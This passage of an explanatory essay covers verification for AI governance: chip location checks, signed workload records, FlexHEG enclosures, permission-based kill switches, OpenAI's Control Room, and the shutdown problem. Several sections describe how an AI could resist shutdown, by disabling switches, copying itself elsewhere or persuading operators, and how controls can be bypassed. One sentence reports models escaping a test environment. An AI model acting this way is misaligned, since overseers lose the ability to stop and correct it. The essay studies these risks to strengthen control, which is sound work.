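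The most serious objection is political. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company that is close to automating AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling it. At level 5, a small group of vetted employees would work with that model in a building closed to everyone else. The measures against spies could also keep out inspectors, and strict secrecy obligations could discourage employees from reporting misconduct. Smaller companies might be unable to afford such a site, and a government that controlled the clearances would influence who could build advanced AI.

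A better answer to this problem is to let outsiders in under the same rules as the staff. Leaving the weights poorly protected would not solve it, because a foreign intelligence service that stole them would be unlikely to share them with the public. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight now that governments regard advanced AI as a strategic asset. A government that pays for a secure site, or lends its clearances to one, could require permanent access for independent inspectors. That condition would be much easier to obtain before the site opens than after.

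## Chips that can prove how they are used

Inspectors who get inside a data centre may still see the wrong chips. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the men allegedly put non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

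A secret key that the manufacturer stores inside a chip is harder to copy than a sticker. Operators can already use such keys to check their own servers, a process called attestation. A regulator or treaty partner has a harder task, because the chip's owner may be cheating. The least ambitious proposal is a location check, which shows roughly where a chip is. Signed workload records would show what it has computed. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would also stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule.

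### A reply within 10 milliseconds

Suppose the US government wants to know whether a chip sold to a company in Singapore is still there. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance.

If the chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, light travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit holds whatever equipment the owner uses, because no signal is faster than light. The 1,000-kilometre limit assumes ordinary fibre, and a well-equipped smuggler could exceed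 this limit by using a radio link.

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so on either figure the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would be nearly useless, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away. To show that a chip is within 150 kilometres, the server would need a reply within one millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. An honest owner in the next city might fail this test because of slow network equipment. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near countries where smuggling is likely.

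A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may be deliberately delaying the signal. A regulator would have to decide how many slow replies justify an investigation.

A fast reply shows where the secret key is, which may not be where the chip is. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen. Someone who took over the trusted server could fake the reply times. The check also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still pass.

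A chip also cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse. If a smuggler diverts a chip on the way and never connects it to the server, the regulator can notice the missing replies only if it has a list of chips that should be replying. Chips can also stop replying because of faults. Engineers at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of their Nvidia accelerators each year for this reason, and at that rate a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the regulator could follow up by picking a serial number at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy.

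The timing system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even several times these amounts would be tiny compared with Nvidia's profits. The follow-up could cost much more, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, is already short of money and staff.

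### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the location check for Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The software is optional for customers, so it can help an honest company show where its chips are, but smugglers will not switch it on.

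The US Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The Senate version introduced in 2025 would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill does not specify a method, but requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

That wording could matter a great deal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the Act as drafted: site inspections, "company attestations", and timed signals from the chip. The attestations seem to be a company's own assurances rather than cryptographic ones. If the Commerce Department accepts them, the Act may add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

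The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had said privately that they could do the tracking. Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But the H100 prototype and Nvidia's development work support his account, at least for the basic timing check. The association has a better case if it means that nobody has run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

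The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill then made little progress until December, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions at a Senate hearing about the diversion of chips to China. By 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill with White House support.

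### Signed records of a chip's work

A treaty partner could know that 50,000 chips are in Singapore without knowing whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are trying to use existing hardware to provide evidence of how chips are used.

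When a training run begins, the machine attests to its software. From then on, a temporary key signs all the code and data that the developer loads. The developer later gives an auditor the full logs, and the auditor confirms that they match the signatures. If the developer had edited the logs to hide a data set, the edited version would have no valid signature.

The developer might still leave out whole periods of work. One remedy is for the hardware to record a fingerprint of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer must later produce the full memory contents for each fingerprint, with the code and data that explain how the chip got from one state to the next.

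Suppose a developer secretly spends 5% of its chips' time on a forbidden project, and an auditor checks the chips at 100 random moments. The chance that all 100 checks miss the project is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the auditor has a better than 99% chance of catching it. If the project takes only 1% of the chips' time, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching it, and the auditor would need about 460 to reach 99%. Large violations are much easier to find than small ones, which suits a treaty concerned with large training runs. The calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict the moments or interfere with the fingerprints.

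Full logs would reveal how a company trains its models, the know-how that RAND found so hard to protect. Petrie and Aarne suggest a program inside the protected part of the machine could check the logs instead and issue a signed certificate showing only that the work met the rule.

Signed records have two serious weaknesses. The developer can run software that keeps no records, so the records provide evidence of a violation at best and cannot prevent one. They also rely on confidential computing. Nvidia's 2025 version covered only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this might be enough for a national regulator, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own chips. A government that controls the building, the staff and the police would find it easier to hide such an effort.

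### Inside a FlexHEG chip

FlexHEG is designed for the harder case, in which the chip's owner may be a rival state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a small "guarantee processor", which can monitor all data entering or leaving the chips. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all this data passes through an "interlock", a component on the chip's only connection to the outside.

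Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train a model on more than 1,000 accelerators at once without permission from both. A developer who wants to start a run would go through the following steps.

1. The developer submits a list of the accelerators that will work together and the connections between them.
2. The guarantee processor beside each accelerator compares the list with the rule. If the list has more than 1,000 entries, it looks for a permit signed by both countries.
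3. Each guarantee processor creates a temporary encryption key and sends it only to the accelerators on the list.
4. During training, the interlocks encrypt all data on its way out and decrypt it on arrival. An accelerator that is not on the list receives only data it cannot read, so it cannot help with the training.
5. When the run ends, the guarantee processors sign a certificate that it stayed within the limit. The certificate need not reveal anything about the model.

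The rule in this example has a loophole. A developer could train on ten separate groups of 1,000 accelerators and combine the results afterwards, so the specification would also have to cover data that leaves a group. The design allows updates so that the two countries could close loopholes like this one. A guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it.

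Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would use about 3% of the chip's capacity. The links carry 900 billion bytes a second, encrypting a byte takes roughly 75 operations, and the chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share is 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (2 × 10^15). Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11%, and encrypting only its slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. Special circuits could do the work more efficiently, but designers would rather place the interlock on the network than beside the memory because encryption there takes less of the chip's capacity.

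The guarantee processor could also repeat a small sample of the accelerator's calculations to confirm that the accelerator is doing what the developer claims. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to check one of the 192 identical computing units on a Blackwell chip.

### What a proof could cover

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor in a FlexHEG chip to be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, with an open design that outsiders can audit. Those qualities would also make it a good candidate for formal verification. They note that the security logic on some of the small control processors inside Nvidia's chips already appears to be formally verified.

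| Part | What a proof could establish | What depends on physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Its program approves only work that meets the written rule | Nobody has replaced the processor or disturbed it while it runs |
| Updates | A new rule loads only with the required signatures | The keys stay secret and the clock stays accurate |
| Interlock | Data leaves only in encrypted form, for approved accelerators | No hidden wire goes round it |
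| Secure enclosure | Very little | Its sensors notice every attempt to get in |

In an attack called voltage glitching, an attacker changes the processor's voltage at the right instant during secure boot, which can make the signature check pass when it should fail. Proving the program correct does not prevent this, because the processor briefly stops following the program.

The enclosure is meant to keep such attackers out. A tamper-evident version only has to show inspectors that somebody has opened it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That is enough if both sides can send inspectors and nobody needs to stop a violation immediately. A tamper-responsive version has sensors, such as a fine wire mesh in the walls, and destroys the chip's keys or the chip itself when somebody breaks in. Petrie and Aarne consider using charged capacitors to burn out the circuits, or coating the chip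 with a material that ignites.

Building such a box around an AI accelerator is difficult. A single Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through walls that are meant to keep probes out. Engineers also cannot open the box to replace a faulty part without destroying the evidence that nobody has tampered with it. One answer is to put spare accelerators in each box and leave broken ones in place.

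Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but breaking into one accelerator would not help much with training a large model. The state would have to open thousands without leaving traces, and nobody knows how much opening each one would cost. By contrast, a flaw in the guarantee processor's program might let an attacker break into every chip remotely at once, so funding for formal verification should go to that program first.

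### Years from use

Britain's ARIA commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, invited proposals for FlexHEG research in 2024. These grants are for research, and nobody has yet provided funding close to the cost of developing a commercial accelerator. The existing FlexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use in detail, which can help identify the kind of work the accelerator is doing. It is still far from being a sealed chip that enforces a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG devices "conceptual" and recommends working in parallel on simpler measures, including chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed.

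Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to its leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so FlexHEG chips would replace them 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia started in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which no longer looks achievable.

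They do not give a price for the finished hardware, but they guess that AI developers might accept extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if national leaders were committed to the idea. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

The quickest route may be to replace the network card, which connects an accelerator to the rest of a large cluster, with a FlexHEG card. The new card could serve as the interlock without any change to the accelerator. Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia's systems and uses similar cards to separate its cloud customers from one another. An attacker could disconnect a card more easily than a part of the chip, so the enclosure would have to contain both the card and the accelerator.

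### The argument over back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. Both the regulator and Nvidia treated hidden control over a chip as unacceptable.

American critics make a related argument about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the government. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The centre mistakenly describes this flaw as a way for outsiders to get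 in. The better lesson for chip tracking is that owners will look for ways to escape the control.

The comparison is weak for a location check. A chip can sign a random number without accepting commands or revealing its data, and engineers could verify the small program that does the signing. The program would still be new code on a sensitive part of the chip, and a badly written version could let attackers in. The comparison is stronger for a FlexHEG chip that can refuse work or destroy itself, because an attacker who learned to trigger this kill switch could disable a country's AI data centres.

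Defenders of FlexHEG reply that the real danger is secret control by one party. They would publish the design so that anyone could look for back doors, and would check randomly chosen chips against the design under a microscope. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. A single dishonest factory could not then approve forbidden work, although a saboteur would have more processors to interfere with.

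Updates would need signatures from several governments. If China and the United States both had to sign, neither could quietly shut down the other's chips by changing the rule, but either could hold up an urgent security patch during a dispute. A treaty could allow one side to install a patch alone if it came with a proof that it leaves the rule unchanged. This would be a good use for the verified software that ARIA is funding.

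Location checks in particular raise a reasonable worry about surveillance, because whoever runs the servers learns where every customer's chips are and when they are switched on, which may be a commercial or military secret. The servers could report only whether a chip is inside the permitted area, and a FlexHEG certificate could disclose equally little.

Chip makers also fear losing sales to competitors whose products do not report to the American government. They may lose little in China, because another measure in the same defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. Buyers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf matter more. Some of them may resent being tracked, but with a reliable location check, American officials might approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

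None of these replies deals fully with the chips already in use. Nvidia could send location software to existing chips, but smugglers would not install it. A treaty could require both sides to register their older accelerators and fit them with new network cards, but inspectors would still have to search for unregistered ones. The problem shrinks as the old chips become obsolete, unless hidden ones remain useful for longer than Petrie and Aarne expect.

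### The demand for verification in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to control the speed of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI said in a statement that the world may at some point need to slow AI progress, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

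The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, which depends on verification. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Each side would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, but neither would want to hand over its best models to prove its own compliance. A certificate from a chip that both sides trust is meant to provide that evidence without revealing the models.

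Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
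- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The announcement does not mention chips. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, complained at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Signed workload records would help with part of this problem, because an expert could confirm that a company's account of its training was complete without publishing the details.

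Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could include a common format for location checks and workload records, which existing chips can partly support. An agreement reached in 2027 could not rely on FlexHEG chips, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would not be in general use before late 2030. But it could commit governments to buying them, which would give a manufacturer a reason to start work on them.

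## Proving that an AI system can be shut down

The hardware proposed for treaties could also serve as an off switch, because a chip that can block forbidden work can also block all work. Proposals for such switches often treat two claims as one. The first is that the switch will work whenever someone triggers it. The second is that the AI will do nothing to prevent this, such as disabling the switch, copying itself to another data centre or persuading the operators not to use it. The first claim is about a circuit and a small program, and engineers proved comparable things about trains in the 1990s. No one knows how to prove the second, which is about how a huge neural network will behave in situations nobody has listed.

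### Who has asked for proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down every machine by issuing no more.

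For the second claim, Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof of meeting a safety specification. An owner who wanted an AI never to escape would run only versions proven unable to. But they consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" to verify easily, so they would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs. Nobody has yet rewritten a leading model in this way.

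They complain that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety in 2023 and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, but they do not ask any government for a specific sum. They expect most of the money to come from companies, which would have to supply proofs before their AI could run, much as drug makers must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Among public programmes, Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI comes closest to funding either proof, because its original gatekeeper would have blocked any action without a proof of safety.

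Politicians have been more interested in the power to order a shutdown than in proving that a system can be shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after certain incidents. Such an order would achieve little unless the system can in fact be shut down.

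### A permission that lasts 60 seconds

Suppose a small controller sits on the power supply to a rack of AI chips. An issuer in another building sends it signed permissions. Each carries its time of issue and expires 60 seconds later. Cutting the power takes at most 5 seconds. The controller has three states.

| State | What the controller does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Supplies no power | A correctly signed permission arrives that has not expired |
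| Running | Supplies power, and remembers the latest expiry time of any permission it has received | The clock reaches that expiry time |
| Stopping | Cuts the power and ignores all permissions | The power is off, within 5 seconds |

The property we want is that if the issuer grants its last permission at time *L*, the chips have no power from *L* + 65 seconds onwards.

We first show that while the controller is running, its stored expiry time is never more than 60 seconds after the most recent permission was issued. The proof is by induction on events, as it was for the keypad lock.

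- At the start the controller is off, so there is nothing to show.
- If a permission arrives, it expires 60 seconds after its own time of issue, which cannot be later than the most recent one.
- If the issuer issues a new permission, the most recent time of issue moves later, which only loosens the limit.
- If the clock reaches the expiry time, the controller is no longer running and there is nothing to show.

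Suppose the issuer issues no permissions after *L*. The remembered expiry time cannot be later than *L* + 60, so the controller leaves the running state by then. A power cut that begins by *L* + 60 is complete by *L* + 65. The controller cannot start again after *L* + 60, because every permission has expired. The chips therefore stay off from *L* + 65.

A small change to the design, counting the 60 seconds from a permission's arrival instead of its issue, would make the proof fail at the step for an arriving permission. The system would still pass any ordinary test, since the chips would stop about a minute after permissions stopped arriving. But an insider could save one old permission and present it again every minute to keep the chips running indefinitely.

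The specification also needs a clause saying that the chips keep running as long as fresh permissions arrive in time. Otherwise, as with the keypad lock, a device that does nothing would satisfy it. If the issuer sends a permission every 15 seconds, the network can usually lose two in a row without harm. An outage of more than a minute would shut down the rack, and an attacker could do the same by blocking the permissions. Permissions lasting ten minutes would make accidental shutdowns rarer, but a dangerous system could then run for ten minutes after the issuer decided to stop it.

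### What the controller takes on trust

The proof assumes that the controller's clock is correct. If someone sets it back by an hour just after the last permission arrives, the chips run for an extra hour. The proof also assumes that all the power passes through the controller. Data centres have backup batteries and generators, so the controller has to sit between these and the chips. A technician who ran a second cable round it would defeat the shutdown without touching the verified program. A sealed enclosure like the one designed for FlexHEG chips would make both kinds of tampering harder. The 5-second limit is also an assumption, which engineers would have to establish by measurement.

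Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can keep the chips running indefinitely. So can an issuer who has been bribed or deceived.

Finally, the theorem covers only one rack. Cutting that rack's power would not stop a copy of the model running in another company's data centre. A hardware limit on outgoing data would help, because at one megabyte a second only 65 megabytes of a one-terabyte model could leave during the 65 seconds. But the AI could start a program on someone else's computer by sending very little data, and that program would keep running after the AI had stopped.

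### The driverless trains of line 14

Railways have long used this kind of mechanism. A driverless train may go only as far as the control system currently allows, and it brakes if that permission runs out. Line 14 of the Paris metro has relied on software of this kind, with a machine-checked proof, to carry passengers since October 1998.

RATP, the state-owned operator, came to formal methods through an earlier project, SACEM, a safety system for the RER A suburban line (Bonvoisin 2017, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*). Development began in 1977. Before SACEM entered service, people became worried about whether its more than 60,000 lines of code were safe. The project then had to build a formal model of the existing program.

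For line 14, RATP wanted the proof to come with the program. The manufacturer, Matra Transport (now part of Siemens), used the B method, in which developers write an abstract description of the system and turn it into a program in small steps. The description includes conditions that must always hold, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. At each step, a tool called Atelier B generates "proof obligations", small theorems that together show that the new version conforms to the previous one. This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof, but the B method also produces the code from the last proved version. According to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, Atelier B "would not have been developed without the RATP". CLEARSY sells the tool, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a customer's role in developing it.

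The developers wrote over 110,000 lines in B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. The Ada code is about nine times the size of the seL4 kernel. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved almost 92% of them automatically. People guided the proofs of the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months, or about 15 proofs per person per working day. This figure excludes the time spent writing the models, so it understates the total effort. The proofs covered only the functions that matter for safety.

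*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that nobody found a bug after the proofs were complete, in later tests or in service. The safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, even though the line had been extended to Saint-Lazare in December 2003, according to Siemens Mobility. CLEARSY now claims more than 25 years of reliability, but it describes the software as "initially developed" with the B method, so it is unclear how much of the 1998 code is still running. The strongest evidence therefore covers about nine years, which is still an excellent record for a program of this size.

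RATP also asked for a proof and then bought the product that had one, which American agencies failed to do for SCOMP. A permission controller for AI chips would need far less code than line 14, so proving it correct should be well within reach. Line 14's record is good evidence that the proved program will do its job. It is weak evidence that the proof's assumptions would survive a determined attack, because trains don't try to evade their controls.

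### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that works somewhat like the permission controller. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on its research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), explains how a job is stopped. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they find a problem, they raise an alarm or, when the risk is high enough, have the job paused. Control Room then marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request.

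The delay arises because that software stores recent permission checks and reuses them for about half a minute. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. By November the system covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, but not its public services, which have their own emergency procedures.

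The 35-second figure rests on OpenAI's own account, and 凤凰网 mentions no outside test. The figure is plausible because the delay cannot exceed the lifetime of a stored check, but this limit holds only if the software always discards expired checks and no job can reach the model by another route. OpenAI overlooked a different kind of route in July, when its models escaped from a test environment. A proof that every request passes through a current check would be much stronger evidence than a measurement and would resemble the proof about the controller.

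OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of each training run. The company concedes that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The case for the stopping mechanism is one of the few parts that avoid this problem, because the mechanism need not change when the model does.

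The 35 seconds also start only after a person or monitoring system decides to act. In September OpenAI described a process that gives its staff 30 minutes to verify an alert. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 90,000 tokens in that time if nothing paused it. Verifying the alert a few minutes sooner would then matter much more than halving the 35 seconds.

### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

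A neural-network verifier proves one kind of statement, that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a certain range. Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a motor from a sensor reading *x* between 0 and 2. It has two units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), and the speed is *a* − *b*. We want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.

A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, so the speed is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because *a* is never 2 when *b* is 0. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at most 1, then *b* is 0 and the speed is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is more than 1, the speed is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 1.

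Each unit can add such a split, so a network with *n* units may have 2^*n* cases. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units and so could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, but their method ruled out most of them together. They proved, for instance, that certain networks would never report that the way was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. By 2022 the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the properties concerned slight changes to particular pictures.

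Some openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. Faster verifiers might close part of that gap. The range of inputs is a harder problem. A statement about shutdown has to cover everything that a user, a website or another AI might send over thousands of steps, and each output affects the next input.

### Saying what counts as resistance

Verifiers also need a specification, and "does not resist shutdown" is hard to turn into one. A specification could forbid the AI from issuing any command that disables the shutdown switch, but the AI might still persuade the operator to wait, hide a fault that would have led to a shutdown, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. A list of forbidden actions leaves out any that its author did not think of.

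A broader rule that forbids any action that makes shutdown less likely would also forbid an AI from doing its work well or truthfully reporting that nothing is wrong, since both have that effect. To allow these, the specification would have to distinguish legitimate ways of influencing the operator from manipulation, a distinction people often cannot agree on. It would also have to define who may order a shutdown, since an AI that runs a hospital's ventilation, for example, should presumably ignore a stranger who tells it to switch off.

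*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a demanding definition from Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), under which an AI should tolerate or assist attempts to turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and keep these properties as it changes. Thorstad uses a narrower definition, under which the AI should, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and not try to prevent the request, while otherwise doing its job well. Even the narrower definition is difficult to verify, because "try" refers to an aim and a verifier can inspect only numbers.

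### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem that people sometimes cite as proof that nobody can verify AI. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

No checking program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever disable its shutdown button. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program *P* ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs *P* in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then disables the button if and only if *P* finishes. Checking whether the new program ever disables the button would then show whether *P* finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *P*.

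Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but a safety regulator does not need one. A regulator can require a proof with each program and reject any program submitted without one. This would exclude some harmless programs, but no harmful program would pass as long as the specification was right. Rice's theorem does not affect the proofs for seL4 and line 14, because they are about particular programs that people wrote with proof in mind.

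The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a real computer has finitely many states, so a safety property that has no proof must have a violation somewhere. We could in principle check every state, but for an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has about 190 billion digits. Size is therefore the practical obstacle for neural networks, though clever proofs can sometimes overcome it, as the collision-avoidance work did on a small scale.

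Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that nobody could prove an AI safe even if it were. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a provably safe design would probably need infeasible amounts of computing power, and that a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant. The worry about physics matters little for an off switch, since a new theory is unlikely to change what happens when the power is cut. The worry about computing power is more serious for proving the AI itself safe, though it is a suspicion that no theorem yet supports.

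### The shutdown problem

Knowing what kind of goals would make an AI accept shutdown would help even without a proof about a real network. Decision theorists call the problem of finding such goals the shutdown problem. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

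Suppose an agent values a full day's work at 10 and a day that ends with a shutdown at noon at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. If it can cut that chance to 10% by interfering with the button, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so it interferes. If the designers raise the value of the shortened day to 12, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. It has no reason to do either only if the shortened day is worth exactly 10, and the two values would stop matching whenever the agent revised its estimate of what the afternoon's work was worth.

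Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. Under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and reliably cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then. One assumption is that the agent does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

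Thorstad objects that this leaves out the effect of the request itself. When a person asks an AI to stop, the AI learns that something may be wrong. Suppose the agent in the example also thinks there is a 0.1% chance that continuing will cause a disaster, which it values at −1,000. Continuing is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, so it continues. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the risk to 5%, continuing is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, and the agent prefers to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring a request, which would violate Thornley's assumption about the button.

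This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that AI will resist shutdown. It does not establish that an AI will comply, because it assumes that the agent shares our view of what a disaster is and trusts the person asking. We would be least sure of those assumptions when we wanted to shut it down. Thorstad replies that people who expect a catastrophe have to argue that the assumptions fail, which is fair in a debate about how likely catastrophe is, but someone who wants a guarantee has to show that they hold.

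A second theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns situations unlike any in training. They assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because AI models generalise. One that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it is unfamiliar. This seems right about typical behaviour, but the evidence for generalisation is empirical, and a proof that an AI can be shut down would have to cover the exceptions too.

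Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time, and that do as well as they can in whatever time they get. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button to delay the end of the game. The agents learned to choose between a short game and a long one almost at random, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in games of either length.

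Thorstad objects that the method makes agents perform worse. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 101. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets 101 coins, while one that chooses at random averages 51. A company would not want a coding agent that abandoned half its long projects. The method is promising and has produced good scores on a test, but those scores don't prove that the agent will never resist shutdown.

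### How models have behaved

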